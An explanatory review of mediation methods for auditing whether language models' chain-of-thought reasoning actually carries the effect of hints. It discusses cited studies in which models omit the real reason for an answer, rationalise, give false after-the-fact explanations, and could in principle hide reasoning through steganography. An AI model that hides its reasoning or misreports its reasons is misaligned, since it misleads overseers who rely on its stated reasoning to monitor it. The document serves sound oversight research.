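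Their simulations also covered designs in which each participant experiences both conditions. The manual for their software, Batailler, Muller and colleagues' *Package 'JSmediation'*, includes an example in which 22 people each judged drugs with both simple and complex names. The hypothesis was that a complex name makes a drug seem more hazardous, which makes people less willing to buy it. An audit that asks the model every question both with and without the hint has the same paired structure, with questions in place of people.

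### The size of the effect

Supporters of the Sobel test can fairly object that a joint significance test produces a p-value but no confidence interval for the indirect effect.

The usual reply, which Yzerbyt and colleagues recommend, is to test the links to establish that there is an indirect effect, then use other methods to calculate its size. Their software fits the regressions and runs the joint significance test, and the user can then add a Monte Carlo interval for ab, which by default uses 5,000 simulated products. In the worked example, the auditor would report a p-value of 0.028 and an indirect effect of 22 points, with an interval from about 1 to 54.

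The two results will sometimes disagree. If each link is 2.0 standard errors from zero, the joint significance p-value is 0.046 and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. But about 4.4% of the simulated products are negative, so the 95% interval includes zero. The disagreement can only go in this direction, because the interval is more cautious than the test. Before seeing the data, an auditor should decide to use the test to judge whether there is an effect and the interval to estimate how large it might be, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever result is more convenient.

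### Links in different questions

A more serious objection is that both links can exist on average even when there is no indirect effect in any single case. Suppose an audit uses 50 simple recall questions and 50 long calculations. On the recall questions, the hint makes the model write at length in favour of B, but the model already knows the answer and gives it regardless of what it has written. On the calculations, the answer depends on the working, but the hint doesn't change the working.

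| Questions | First link, a | Second link, b | Indirect effect, ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 recall questions | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 calculations | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

An auditor who estimates the average of each link will find 0.4 for both. With enough runs, both link tests will reject, and the product of the averages suggests an indirect effect of 16 points, even though the hint does not act through the reasoning on any question. The proof of the 5% limit still holds, because it limits only how often the test rejects when at least one average link is zero. The Sobel test fails in the same way because it also multiplies the two averages. The true average effect is the product of the averages plus the covariance of a and b across questions. Here the covariance is −0.16, so the true average effect is zero.

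Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, makes this point about another popular measure, which gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from people with a similar background. Miles calls the hypothesis that no individual has an indirect effect the "sharp mediational null", and argues that a measure of mediation should be zero whenever it is true. Pearl's natural indirect effect meets this requirement, but the randomised measure can fail it when the treatment also affects some other factor that influences both mediator and outcome. In Miles's counterexample, the treatment affects the mediator in one group and the mediator affects the outcome in the other. The measure can come arbitrarily close to 0.25, the value the table would also give if its links of 0.8 were 1. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence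 of intermediate confounding* accepts the criticism and proposes measures intended to avoid it.

Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had already replied to this kind of example in 2017, in a passage that Miles quotes. They wrote that it would require "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that ruling out such settings is an extra assumption, and that the measure can still have the wrong sign when the two groups partly overlap.

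The same can happen to the product of average links. Suppose we combine 45 questions of each kind from the table with ten on which the hint makes the model argue against the professor, with a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. The average links are then 0.31 and 0.41. Their product suggests that the hint adds 13 points through the reasoning, but its true average indirect effect is −2.5 points.

Complete separation seems unlikely in an audit. On hard questions, the model may well both rely more on its working and be influenced more by the professor, so the two links would tend to occur together and the product of the averages would be too small. But an auditor who mixes easy and hard questions can't be sure of this.

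Miles points out that nobody can identify an indirect effect for one person, but a language model can answer the same question hundreds of times under each prompt. The auditor can therefore estimate a and b for each question, multiply them within the question, and then average the products. To claim mediation on particular questions, the auditor would again need a correction, this time for the number of questions. With 40 questions and no indirect effect on any of them, joint significance tests at the 5% level could still produce two false findings on average. A Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off for each question to 0.125%.

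Even on a single question, a treatment can affect the mediator, and the mediator can affect the outcome, without the treatment having any effect through the mediator. Miles gives the example of a mediator with three levels, where the treatment moves a person from level 2 to level 1 but the outcome changes only at level 3. The same can happen with reasoning text, which can vary in far more than three ways. A hint might make the model's reasoning more deferential in tone, while the answer depends only on whether the arithmetic is right. If the auditor tests for any change in the text and then for any dependence on the text, both tests will reject. Using one score for both links helps only if the score measures the part of the text that the hint changes and the answer depends on. A text swap is a more direct check because it uses the text that the hint produced.

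## The case for swapping the reasoning text and measuring the change directly

The Sobel test and the joint significance test both infer the indirect effect from separate estimates of the two links. Supporters of swapping the reasoning text and measuring the change directly see this as a workaround that researchers need when studying people but can often avoid when studying language models.

Nobody can observe the mixed cells in people. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows how this limits an ordinary experiment, in which researchers randomise only the treatment. When the mediator and outcome each have two possible values, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero unless researchers make further assumptions, however many people take part. The experiment alone therefore cannot settle whether the effect is positive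 or negative.

A second experiment that manipulates the mediator does not solve the problem by itself, because multiplying the average effects of the two links can give the wrong sign, as Imai (2022) also points out in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*. With a language model, an auditor can run the missing combinations directly by swapping the reasoning text between prompts.

### Crossover experiments on people

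Imai and colleagues proposed a crossover design to attempt the same with people. Researchers randomly assign each person to the treatment or control condition and record the mediator and the outcome. They then switch each person to the other condition while holding the mediator at its earlier value. People who had the treatment first are now in the control condition with the mediator at its treated level. The indirect effect is their average outcome in the second period minus the average first-period outcome of people who began in the control condition.

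The design assumes that the first period does not affect the second, and that the outcome is the same whether the mediator reaches a value naturally or the researchers impose it. Imai and colleagues call the second assumption consistency. Without these assumptions, the second period adds no information about the indirect effect.

They suggest applying the design to racial discrimination in hiring, with an applicant's qualifications as the mediator. Researchers would send out real résumés from Black applicants, some under the original names and some under white-sounding names. The difference in callbacks would measure the part of the effect of race that does not go through qualifications. The two versions of a résumé would go to different employers, because an employer who received both might remember the first.

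The first assumption is easy to satisfy with a language model, because earlier runs don't affect a fresh one. The auditor can also run every question in all four combinations of prompt and reasoning. Consistency is less certain, since a model may respond differently to reasoning it would not have written for the given prompt.

### Carrying out a text swap

For one question, the auditor would:

1. Run the plain prompt and save the reasoning text, then do the same with the hinted prompt.
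2. Place each text after each prompt, which gives four inputs.
3. Mark the reasoning as finished in each input and record the probability that the model answers B.

An auditor with access to the model's token probabilities can read the probability of B directly. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many are B.

The auditor could also leave the reasoning open, so that the model can add to it before answering. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) compares both methods in experiments that move partial reasoning from one model to another. In its "force-answer mode" the second model must answer from the text provided, and in its "free-generation mode" it can continue reasoning first. Macar and colleagues used the open version. They cut a hinted text after each sentence, placed the first part after the plain prompt and generated 100 continuations. The rate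 of the professor's answer usually rose gradually as they included more sentences. An open swap can give a different result from a closed one because the model can correct the transplanted reasoning before it answers.

Inserting a passage the experimenter chose is a different experiment from swapping the reasoning text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a hint at the start of the model's reasoning and kept the query identical, so that they could attribute any change in the answer to the inserted text. This tests the second link, from reasoning to answer, but not the first, from prompt to reasoning, because the prompt never changes. To measure the indirect effect, the auditor needs the reasoning text that the changed prompt produces.

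### A worked example with a large interaction

Suppose the four inputs give these average probabilities of B:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10% | 25% |
| Hinted prompt | 30% | 80% |

The total effect of the hint is 80 − 10 = 70 points. The direct effect, with the plain reasoning held fixed, is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The indirect effect, with the plain prompt held fixed, is 25 − 10 = 15 points. The direct and indirect effects add up to 35 points, half of the total.

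The other half is an interaction between the prompt and the reasoning, which can be calculated from all four cells:

80 − 25 − 30 + 10 = 35

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses this formula and calls the result the mediated interaction effect. It measures how much the direct effect grows when the hinted reasoning replaces the plain reasoning, here from 20 points to 55.

If the auditor holds the hinted prompt fixed instead, the indirect effect is 80 − 30 = 50 points, because it now includes the interaction. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls this the "total" natural indirect effect, and calls it the "pure" natural indirect effect when the untreated condition is held fixed. The reasoning carries 71% of the hint's effect by the total measure and 21% by the pure one.

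Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The 15 points show how far the hinted reasoning moves the model towards B when the professor's opinion is absent from the prompt. The 50 points show how much of the hint's effect would disappear if the professor's sentence stayed in the prompt but no longer changed the reasoning. The second usually matters more to an overseer, because whatever is influencing the model will normally still be in the prompt when it answers. An auditor who fitted a regression with no interaction term to equal numbers of runs from the four cells would get 32.5 points, which is wrong for both prompts.

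An interaction can also hide an indirect effect completely. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. Similarly, a model might answer B 80% of the time when it has both the professor's opinion and a one-sided argument, but only 10% of the time when it has just one or neither. An auditor who swapped the reasoning only with the plain prompt would then find no indirect effect, while the same swap with the hinted prompt would show an indirect effect of 70 points.

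### A test on paired differences

For each question, the auditor keeps the prompt the same and subtracts the probability of B with the plain reasoning from the probability with the hinted reasoning. The average of these differences is the estimated indirect effect. Calculating it doesn't multiply estimates together, so the auditor can use a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

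Suppose an audit of 40 questions gives averages of 10% and 25%, the probabilities in each cell have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and the correlation between the cells is 0.8. The differences then have a standard deviation of 12.6 points and their average has a standard error of 2.0, which gives a 95% interval from about 11 to 19 points. With separate sets of questions for the two cells, the standard error would have been 4.5 and the interval about 6 to 24. Pairing narrows the interval because a question on which the model tends to answer B has a higher probability in both cells, and the subtraction removes that shared part.

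The auditor could also bootstrap the questions, keeping all four cells of each question together. The same methods work for the direct effect, the interaction and the indirect effect under the hinted prompt, since each is a difference calculated within a question. If the auditor draws several reasoning texts per question, the simplest approach is to average their results first, so that each question counts once.

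*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long inputs, uses paired bootstrap intervals for a related kind of transplant. The researchers moved parts of a model's internal state, instead of text, from one run to another and checked whether the model continued as it had in the source run. The transplant raised the rate of matching continuations by 38.3 percentage points (interval 10.0 to 66.0) compared with putting the model's own state back, but by only 16.0 points (interval 4.2 to 29.0) compared with a random control.

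A text swap needs a similar control. The auditor can draw a second text under the plain prompt and replace the first with it. This measures how much the answer changes when the two texts differ for reasons unrelated to the hint.

### When there is no indirect effect

The paired test treats the different forms of the composite null much more evenly than the tests based on links do.

- If the hint does not affect the reasoning (a = 0), both texts come from the same distribution. Swapping them can change the answer to a particular question, but the changes go in both directions and average out to zero.
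- If the reasoning does not affect the answer (b = 0), every difference is exactly zero when the auditor reads the model's probabilities. When the auditor counts sampled answers, the differences are sampling noise with an average of zero.
- If neither link exists, the result is the same as when b = 0.

With sampled answers and enough questions, the test therefore rejects a true null in about 5% of audits, even at the double null, where the joint significance test rejects it in 0.25%.

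Exact zeros are more common under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. A prompt then produces the same reasoning every time, and if the hint changes none of the tokens in that reasoning, swapping the texts changes nothing. If this happens on every question, the t statistic is zero divided by zero. The auditor doesn't need the statistic in that case, because identical texts cannot have carried the hint's influence.

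When most differences are zero, a bootstrap can reject the null too easily. Suppose 36 of the 40 differences are zero and four are positive. A bootstrap sample of 40 questions misses all four positive ones only 1.5% of the time, so a 95% percentile interval excludes zero and the auditor rejects the null. But if positive and negative differences were equally likely, all four would have the same sign one time in eight, so a sign test, which ignores the zeros and uses only the signs of the rest, gives a p-value of 0.125. The sign test needs at least six differences in the same direction to reach significance at the 5% level.

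Even with greedy decoding, an irrelevant hint can change the reasoning text. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small edit to the prompt can change which one the model picks, and that can alter the rest of the reasoning.

### Altered questions in 2024

Paul and colleagues used an early form of this design, but changed the question instead of adding a hint. They had GPT-4 write altered questions with different answers for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and for a test of causal understanding. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they replaced the numbers automatically. They removed poor alterations by hand, collected reasoning for both versions of each question, and then paired each version with the reasoning for the other.

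Just as their indirect effect is the accuracy lost by replacing the reasoning, their direct effect is the accuracy lost by replacing the question. For the two largest models, which wrote their own reasoning, the results in percentage points were:

| | StrategyQA, 500 questions | GSM8K, 300 questions | Causal understanding, 175 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, indirect effect | 15.3 | 56.3 | 21.1 |
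| ChatGPT, direct effect | 9.1 | 1.0 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4, indirect effect | 40.0 | 21.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4, direct effect | 22.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues give no p-values or intervals for these figures, but the sample sizes limit the uncertainty. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the difference for each question can only be −1, 0 or 1. With 500 questions and an average difference of 40 points, the standard error cannot exceed 4.1 points, and the 95% interval is no wider than about 32 to 48. GPT-4's indirect effect on StrategyQA is therefore well above zero. The gap between ChatGPT's indirect and direct effects on the same questions is 6 points and could be due to chance.

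In a second set of experiments, they gave twelve models reasoning written by GPT-4. This time they report p-values but don't name the test. Some of these p-values are hard to reconcile with the effect sizes. For Stable Vicuna, the indirect effect on causal understanding was 0.6 points, or about one question in 175, with a p-value below 0.01. No ordinary paired test would give such a small p-value for a net change of one question, so the p-value presumably refers to some other comparison. The indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. For ChatGPT on StrategyQA, it was 15.3 points with ChatGPT's own reasoning and 2.6 points with GPT-4's.

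Accuracy is also an awkward outcome for measuring mediation, because a model cannot lose more accuracy than it had to begin with. When Paul and colleagues sorted GSM8K problems by the number of reasoning steps, the indirect effect for LLaMA-3-70B fell from 67 points at two steps to 37.5 at six. They conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful, meaning that the model uses it less reliably to reach a correct answer. But if the model already answered fewer of the longer problems correctly, that alone could shrink the indirect effect.

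Altering the question also often produces substitute reasoning that is obviously wrong for the original question. On GSM8K, GPT-4 frequently treated the substituted steps as incorrect and then produced correct ones, which reduced its indirect effect. Reasoning written under a professor's hint still addresses the original question.

### Three kinds of hint

Zaman and Srivastava applied the design to hints. They tested three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on StrategyQA and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. They also tested two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA.

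Besides the professor's opinion, they used a "metadata" hint and a "black squares" hint. The metadata hint gave the suggested answer in XML, a format for labelling data. For the black squares hint, they put black squares beside the correct options in a few solved examples, then beside the suggested option in the question itself.

In one of their examples, the hint changed the reasoning without appearing in it. The question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. Without a hint, the model reasoned that the path must be complete and answered "closed". With a metadata hint, it reasoned that the path must be unobstructed and answered "open".

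Their direct effect holds the plain reasoning fixed and their indirect effect holds the plain prompt fixed, so neither uses the cell with both the hinted prompt and the hinted reasoning. In the worked example, the two effects would be 20 and 15 points, which leaves out the 35 points of interaction. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how the total effect divides between the prompt and the reasoning.

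Zaman and Srivastava calculated 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples with the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) method, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. They analysed reasoning that did not mention the hint.

With the professor hint, the interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three small models on all three datasets. Gemma's direct effect was significantly larger than its indirect effect on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, but Llama-3-8B's indirect effect was larger than its direct effect on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. Among the larger models, the indirect effect was significant for Llama-3.3-70B on both datasets and for Qwen on StrategyQA.

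The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata reveals the answer outright, so the model writes reasoning to justify it, whereas the squares are subtle enough that the reasoning helps determine the answer.

Qwen's indirect effects under the metadata hint were negative on both datasets. When reasoning it wrote with the hint present was placed after the plain prompt, the hinted option became less likely. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning may play a suppressive role in such models. An auditor who tested only for positive effects would miss this.

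They also found that the hinted reasoning reduced the total probability of the other options. They take this as evidence that reasoning can work by ruling out alternatives as well as by supporting the hinted option. But if the option letters shared all of the probability, any fall in the others would equal the rise in the hinted one. The two measures can differ only because the model gives some probability to tokens that are not option letters.

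### Selecting cases after seeing the answers

The way Zaman and Srivastava chose the hinted option could by itself produce a positive indirect effect. They picked it from the options the model had not chosen under the plain prompt, so the plain reasoning in the comparison always led to some other answer. Replacing that reasoning with almost any different text would therefore make the hinted option more likely on average.

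Suppose a question has two options, A and B, the model's reasoning favours each half the time, and the answer always follows the reasoning. Suppose also that the hint has no influence, so its true indirect effect is zero. The auditor runs the plain prompt once, gets A and therefore hints at B. The reasoning under the hinted prompt favours B half the time by chance, so the estimated indirect effect is 50 points. If the auditor keeps only the runs in which the model switched to B, the estimate is 100 points.

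Zaman and Srivastava used greedy decoding, which limits this problem but does not remove it, because an irrelevant change to the prompt can still change the text. Their test of whether the reasoning mentions the hint covers only questions on which the model switched to the hinted option. If the mediation estimates use the same questions, this selection may also help explain the difference between hints. On ARC-Easy, the metadata hint made Gemma switch on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, so chance could account for few of the switches. The black squares made it switch on only 69. On some of those, the reasoning may have changed by chance and led to the hinted option, which would show up as an indirect effect.

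Macar and colleagues chose their 40 questions from 100 runs under each prompt, so chance had less influence on which questions they kept. But for each question they transplanted a text that had ended in the professor's answer, and such a text probably raises the chance of that answer wherever it is placed. Transplanting unhinted texts that happened to end in the same answer would show how much of the rise is due to the hint.

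An auditor can avoid these problems by choosing the hinted option before running the model and keeping every question. If the audit must focus on questions where the hint works, the auditor can identify them with one set of runs and estimate the effects with a new set of runs.

Selecting texts by their content is also difficult. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model as a judge to find reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint, and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 texts. The verdicts matched on 80. But only 36% of the texts the judge marked as acknowledging the hint did (its precision), and it found only 31% of the texts that did (its recall).

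These percentages fit five correct detections, nine false alarms, eleven misses and 75 correct rejections. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgement" would have been right 84 times. Of the 86 texts that the judge labelled as not acknowledging the hint, 11 (13%) did acknowledge it.

The mediation analysis seems to have used a stricter, word-based rule. With the professor hint on OpenbookQA, the judge passed 55 of Qwen's texts, but Zaman and Srivastava dropped this combination because none of its reasoning was free of hint-related words. A strict filter gives more certainty that the remaining texts don't mention the hint, but it changes the quantity being estimated. The hint may have its largest effect through texts that openly mention the professor's opinion, and the filter removes them. An auditor who wants the hint's average indirect effect should calculate it from all the texts,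 then report separately on those that don't mention the hint.

### When regression is still needed

A swap measures the effect of a whole text without showing which part matters. Macar and colleagues used regression to study which parts matter when Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job applicants. They varied the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnicity and gender, and treated 16 groups of similar sentences as mediators. The mediation was significant for five of eight résumés, and on average the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect.

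Their data also show how regression can overestimate a sentence's effect on the answer. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the applicant 99% of the time. But when they regenerated the reasoning from just before and just after that sentence, the sentence made almost no difference to the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

Auditors outside the AI companies may have to use other methods. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on LessWrong, reports that recent Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, provide only a summary of their reasoning, as do all the GPT and Gemini models it tested. Pasting a summary after another prompt does not test the text the model used. For these models, a proper text swap requires the developer's cooperation.

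## The case that mediation tests do not measure faithfulness

A text swap can show that the hinted reasoning makes a model more likely to answer B, but not whether that reasoning is a true account of why the model chose B. According to the fourth position, these are separate questions, and an auditor who answers one may learn little about the other.

### Question, text, answer

An early version of the argument appears in nostalgebraist's blog post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), which defends reading the chain-of-thought and criticises how researchers had tested it. Researchers want to know whether the model reached its conclusion by the argument in the text. Nobody understands a model's internal computation well enough to check this, so researchers test an easier claim, that the question influences the answer only through the text. In mediation terms, the claim is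 that the question has no direct effect on the answer.

According to nostalgebraist, a chain of thought can be accurate without affecting the answer. On an easy question, the model may compute the answer before it writes anything. The chain of thought and the answer then both come from that computation, which the chain of thought can still describe accurately.

Mediation is also not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could write a text that appears to argue for A because of one fact, while its choice of words encodes a different argument for A. This is called steganography. The answer would depend entirely on the text, but a reader would misunderstand the model's reason for it.

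The Sobel test, the joint significance test and the text swap require only some indirect effect, which is a weaker requirement than the absence of a direct one, but they still don't measure faithfulness in the same two cases. In the easy question, the second link, from the text to the answer, is zero, so the tests should find no mediation even though the text is accurate. In the steganography case, the text misleads, but the tests should find strong mediation.

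nostalgebraist also doubts that an answer ought to depend on the text alone. Imagine that an experimenter asks you which language people in Paris mostly speak, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to supply the last word. "French" is true but contradicts what you have just said, and "Italian" is consistent but false. Experiments that corrupt a model's reasoning put it in this position, and count "French" as the unfaithful answer.

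Steganography is hypothetical here, and nostalgebraist expects it only if training gives models a strong incentive to hide their reasoning. But ordinary rationalisation can also produce a chain of thought that influences the answer without accurately explaining it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on new questions, and wrote detailed justifications for wrong answers without mentioning the ordering. If a model then follows the argument it has written, the text transmits the effect of the ordering while giving a false reason for the answer.

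### Influence, honesty and predictability

The word "faithfulness" can refer to at least three properties of a reasoning text.

A chain of thought has influence if its text affects the answer. Suppose a professor's hint causes a model to write a bad argument for B, and that argument then leads it to choose B. The text has influence even though it never mentions the professor.

Another is honesty, which means the text states what affected the answer. Suppose a different model always defers to professors, whatever it writes. Its reasoning is "The professor says B, so I will go with B." This is true, but the model would still answer B if an auditor replaced the reasoning and left the professor's sentence in the prompt.

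The last is predictability, meaning a reader can tell from the text what the model will do. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a made-up example in which a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. The dream is a lie, but a reader can follow the calculation to 23 and see that the calculation has nothing to do with the original problem.

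Predictability also depends on what the reader wants to predict. Someone who reads the bad argument for B can predict that the model will answer B this time, but not that it would have argued for C if the professor had preferred C.

### Hint-verbalization tests

Hint-verbalization tests are meant to measure honesty. The tester asks a model the same question with and without a hint, keeps the cases where the hint changes the answer to the suggested option, and counts how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The tester never edits or transplants the reasoning, so the result does not show whether the text influenced the answer.

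The best-known figures come from Anthropic, where Chen and colleagues published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the design and repeats it on other models. Chen's group added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

- a person's opinion about the answer
- an earlier answer attributed to the model itself
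- a visual pattern marking the suggested option
- metadata containing the answer
- code that appeared to grade the answer
- a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, made a model exploit hints more often, but the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

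Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 do not hold for reasoning models in general. Models acknowledged the earlier-answer hint least often, at 35.5%.

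The rates depend heavily on how the tester decides what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a person's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The rates also depend on which text the tester reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers.

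A model may switch to the suggested option by chance, without using the hint, and then it has nothing to acknowledge. Such switches distort these tests, as they do text swaps. METR avoided this by using hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a model can rarely guess, and keeping only those the model got wrong in all ten attempts when it had no clue. If the model then answered correctly when given the clue, it had almost certainly used it.

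### Inserted reasons

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* inserted hints into the model's own reasoning and measured the hints' influence and the model's honesty on the same runs. The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that models almost always include, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

They then inserted a reason to leave the item out. The "extreme" version was an outburst of hatred for humans, and the "plausible" version for Einstein was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Three models answered each request 100 times without an inserted reason and 100 times with each version, for a total of 45,000 responses. The researchers then asked the models why they had not mentioned the item.

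| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Included the item, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Included the item, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Admitted the extreme reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Admitted the plausible reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, but the models usually gave some other explanation afterwards, such as wanting a list that covered a range of scientific fields. In one of the few admissions, the model described an unprofessional instruction in its private reasoning, which suggests that the earlier text was still available to it when it replied.

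The admission rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question when the item was missing, but it reports 30,000 follow-ups, which is also the number of runs with an inserted reason. If the researchers asked the question after every run, they sometimes asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had left out an item that was on its list. If all the admissions came from runs in which the item was missing, the rate among those runs would be 63% (35.3/56.4) for the plausible reason but still only 7% for the extreme reason.

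The experiment is better evidence against asking a model to explain itself than against reading its reasoning, because the real reason for leaving out Einstein was in the reasoning text and the later explanation was false. The researchers also invented that reason, so the result does not show how often models give honest accounts of reasons they came up with themselves.

### One text for many computations

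Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning should not count as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treated it as a way of interpreting the model. For the text to be faithful, in their sense, it must meet three conditions:

- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.
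- The answer depends on it. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces a statement with its opposite, that statement was irrelevant.
- It is complete, in that it discloses all the relevant causes of the answer.

A mediation test provides evidence only about the second condition. Barez and colleagues state that a text can be causal without being faithful, because steps the text omits may also have contributed to the answer.

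They expect such omissions because a Transformer processes information along many paths at once, while a text presents one step after another. When asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar problems, but its text would probably describe only one of these. Researchers who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

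Redundant paths also make influence harder to interpret. If the model deletes or ignores one route to the answer, another may produce the same answer, so a step that contributed can appear irrelevant when an experimenter removes it.

The conditions are demanding, and an auditor might not want all of them. An auditor checking for honesty would presumably welcome the sentence "I chose B because the professor did", even though deferring to a professor may not be sound reasoning about the question. The second condition also conflicts with nostalgebraist's argument. An accurate text about an easy question fails it, because the model would give the right answer even if someone reversed every statement in the text. In both critiques, a text can influence the answer without being an honest account of it, but they differ on whether an honest account must influence the answer.

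### Looking for the mediator inside the model

A more radical objection is that researchers have chosen the wrong mediator. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that they should by default study the sequence of internal states through which the model works towards an answer, which the text reports only in part. Wang compares this view with two alternatives, that the reasoning happens mainly in the visible text and that models improve simply because writing more gives them more computation.

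To tell these apart, Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions. One is an unmodified baseline. Two change the text, one by altering task-relevant content and the other by adding a similar amount of text without that content. Two change the internal states, one in a targeted way and one as a sham. The last only gives the model extra computation. Without the controls, a researcher could mistake the benefit of extra computation for an effect of what the text says.

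Wang also sets out tests that an internal state must pass before it counts as a mediator:

1. The researcher can detect it before the text expresses the same commitment.
2. Removing it does more damage than a matched sham removal.
3. Copying it into another run restores more performance than copying a random state.
4. Its effects are larger than those of the strongest sham.
5. Keeping the state and corrupting the text does less damage than keeping the text and removing the state.

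On GSM8K-Platinum, a revised set of school mathematics problems, removing the state lowered the score by 8.6 points more than the sham did, and copying it in restored 6.3 points more than the sham. In the direct comparison, the internal state was 4.9 points ahead of the text. On HotpotQA, where Wang made the model's answer depend on a visible plan for finding information, the text was 1.9 points ahead. On a set of harder mathematics problems, methods that used more computation did best. Wang therefore presents internal states as the default place to look for the mediator, but accepts that the text can be the main mediator when the task requires it.

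This doesn't rule out mediation by the text, because both kinds of mediator can be part of the same causal chain. A hint can change the internal states that produce the text, and the text can then change the internal states that produce the answer. The text can only affect the answer through internal states, since the model has to read it. The comparison with corrupted text also has the same problem as the Paris example: a model may keep its answer when the text is corrupted because it detects the error, even if it would have relied on its original reasoning.

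### The reply from supporters of mediation tests

Supporters of mediation tests can accept that a text can influence the answer without being honest, and still insist on testing for influence. If the text has no effect on the answer, an auditor has little reason to treat it as part of the decision, however sensible it sounds. Barez and colleagues themselves recommend causal tests of the text, because a text that affects the answer at least shows steps that contributed to it.

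Zaman and Srivastava also object to the hint-verbalization tests. Any short text must leave out most of a model's computation, so a text that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In their experiments with small models, at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test in every setting. They then replaced some of the failed texts with three dots. This often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one small model, so the texts influenced the answer even though they didn't mention the hint. Their text swaps also showed that a text can carry a hint's effect without naming the hint.

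Zaman and Srivastava tested the incompleteness explanation by generating 128 responses per question and estimating the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. They counted only responses that gave the hinted answer. With the professor hint, this chance approached 90% for Gemma at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the two small Llama models. With the metadata and black-squares hints, drawing more responses made little difference for any of the three models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

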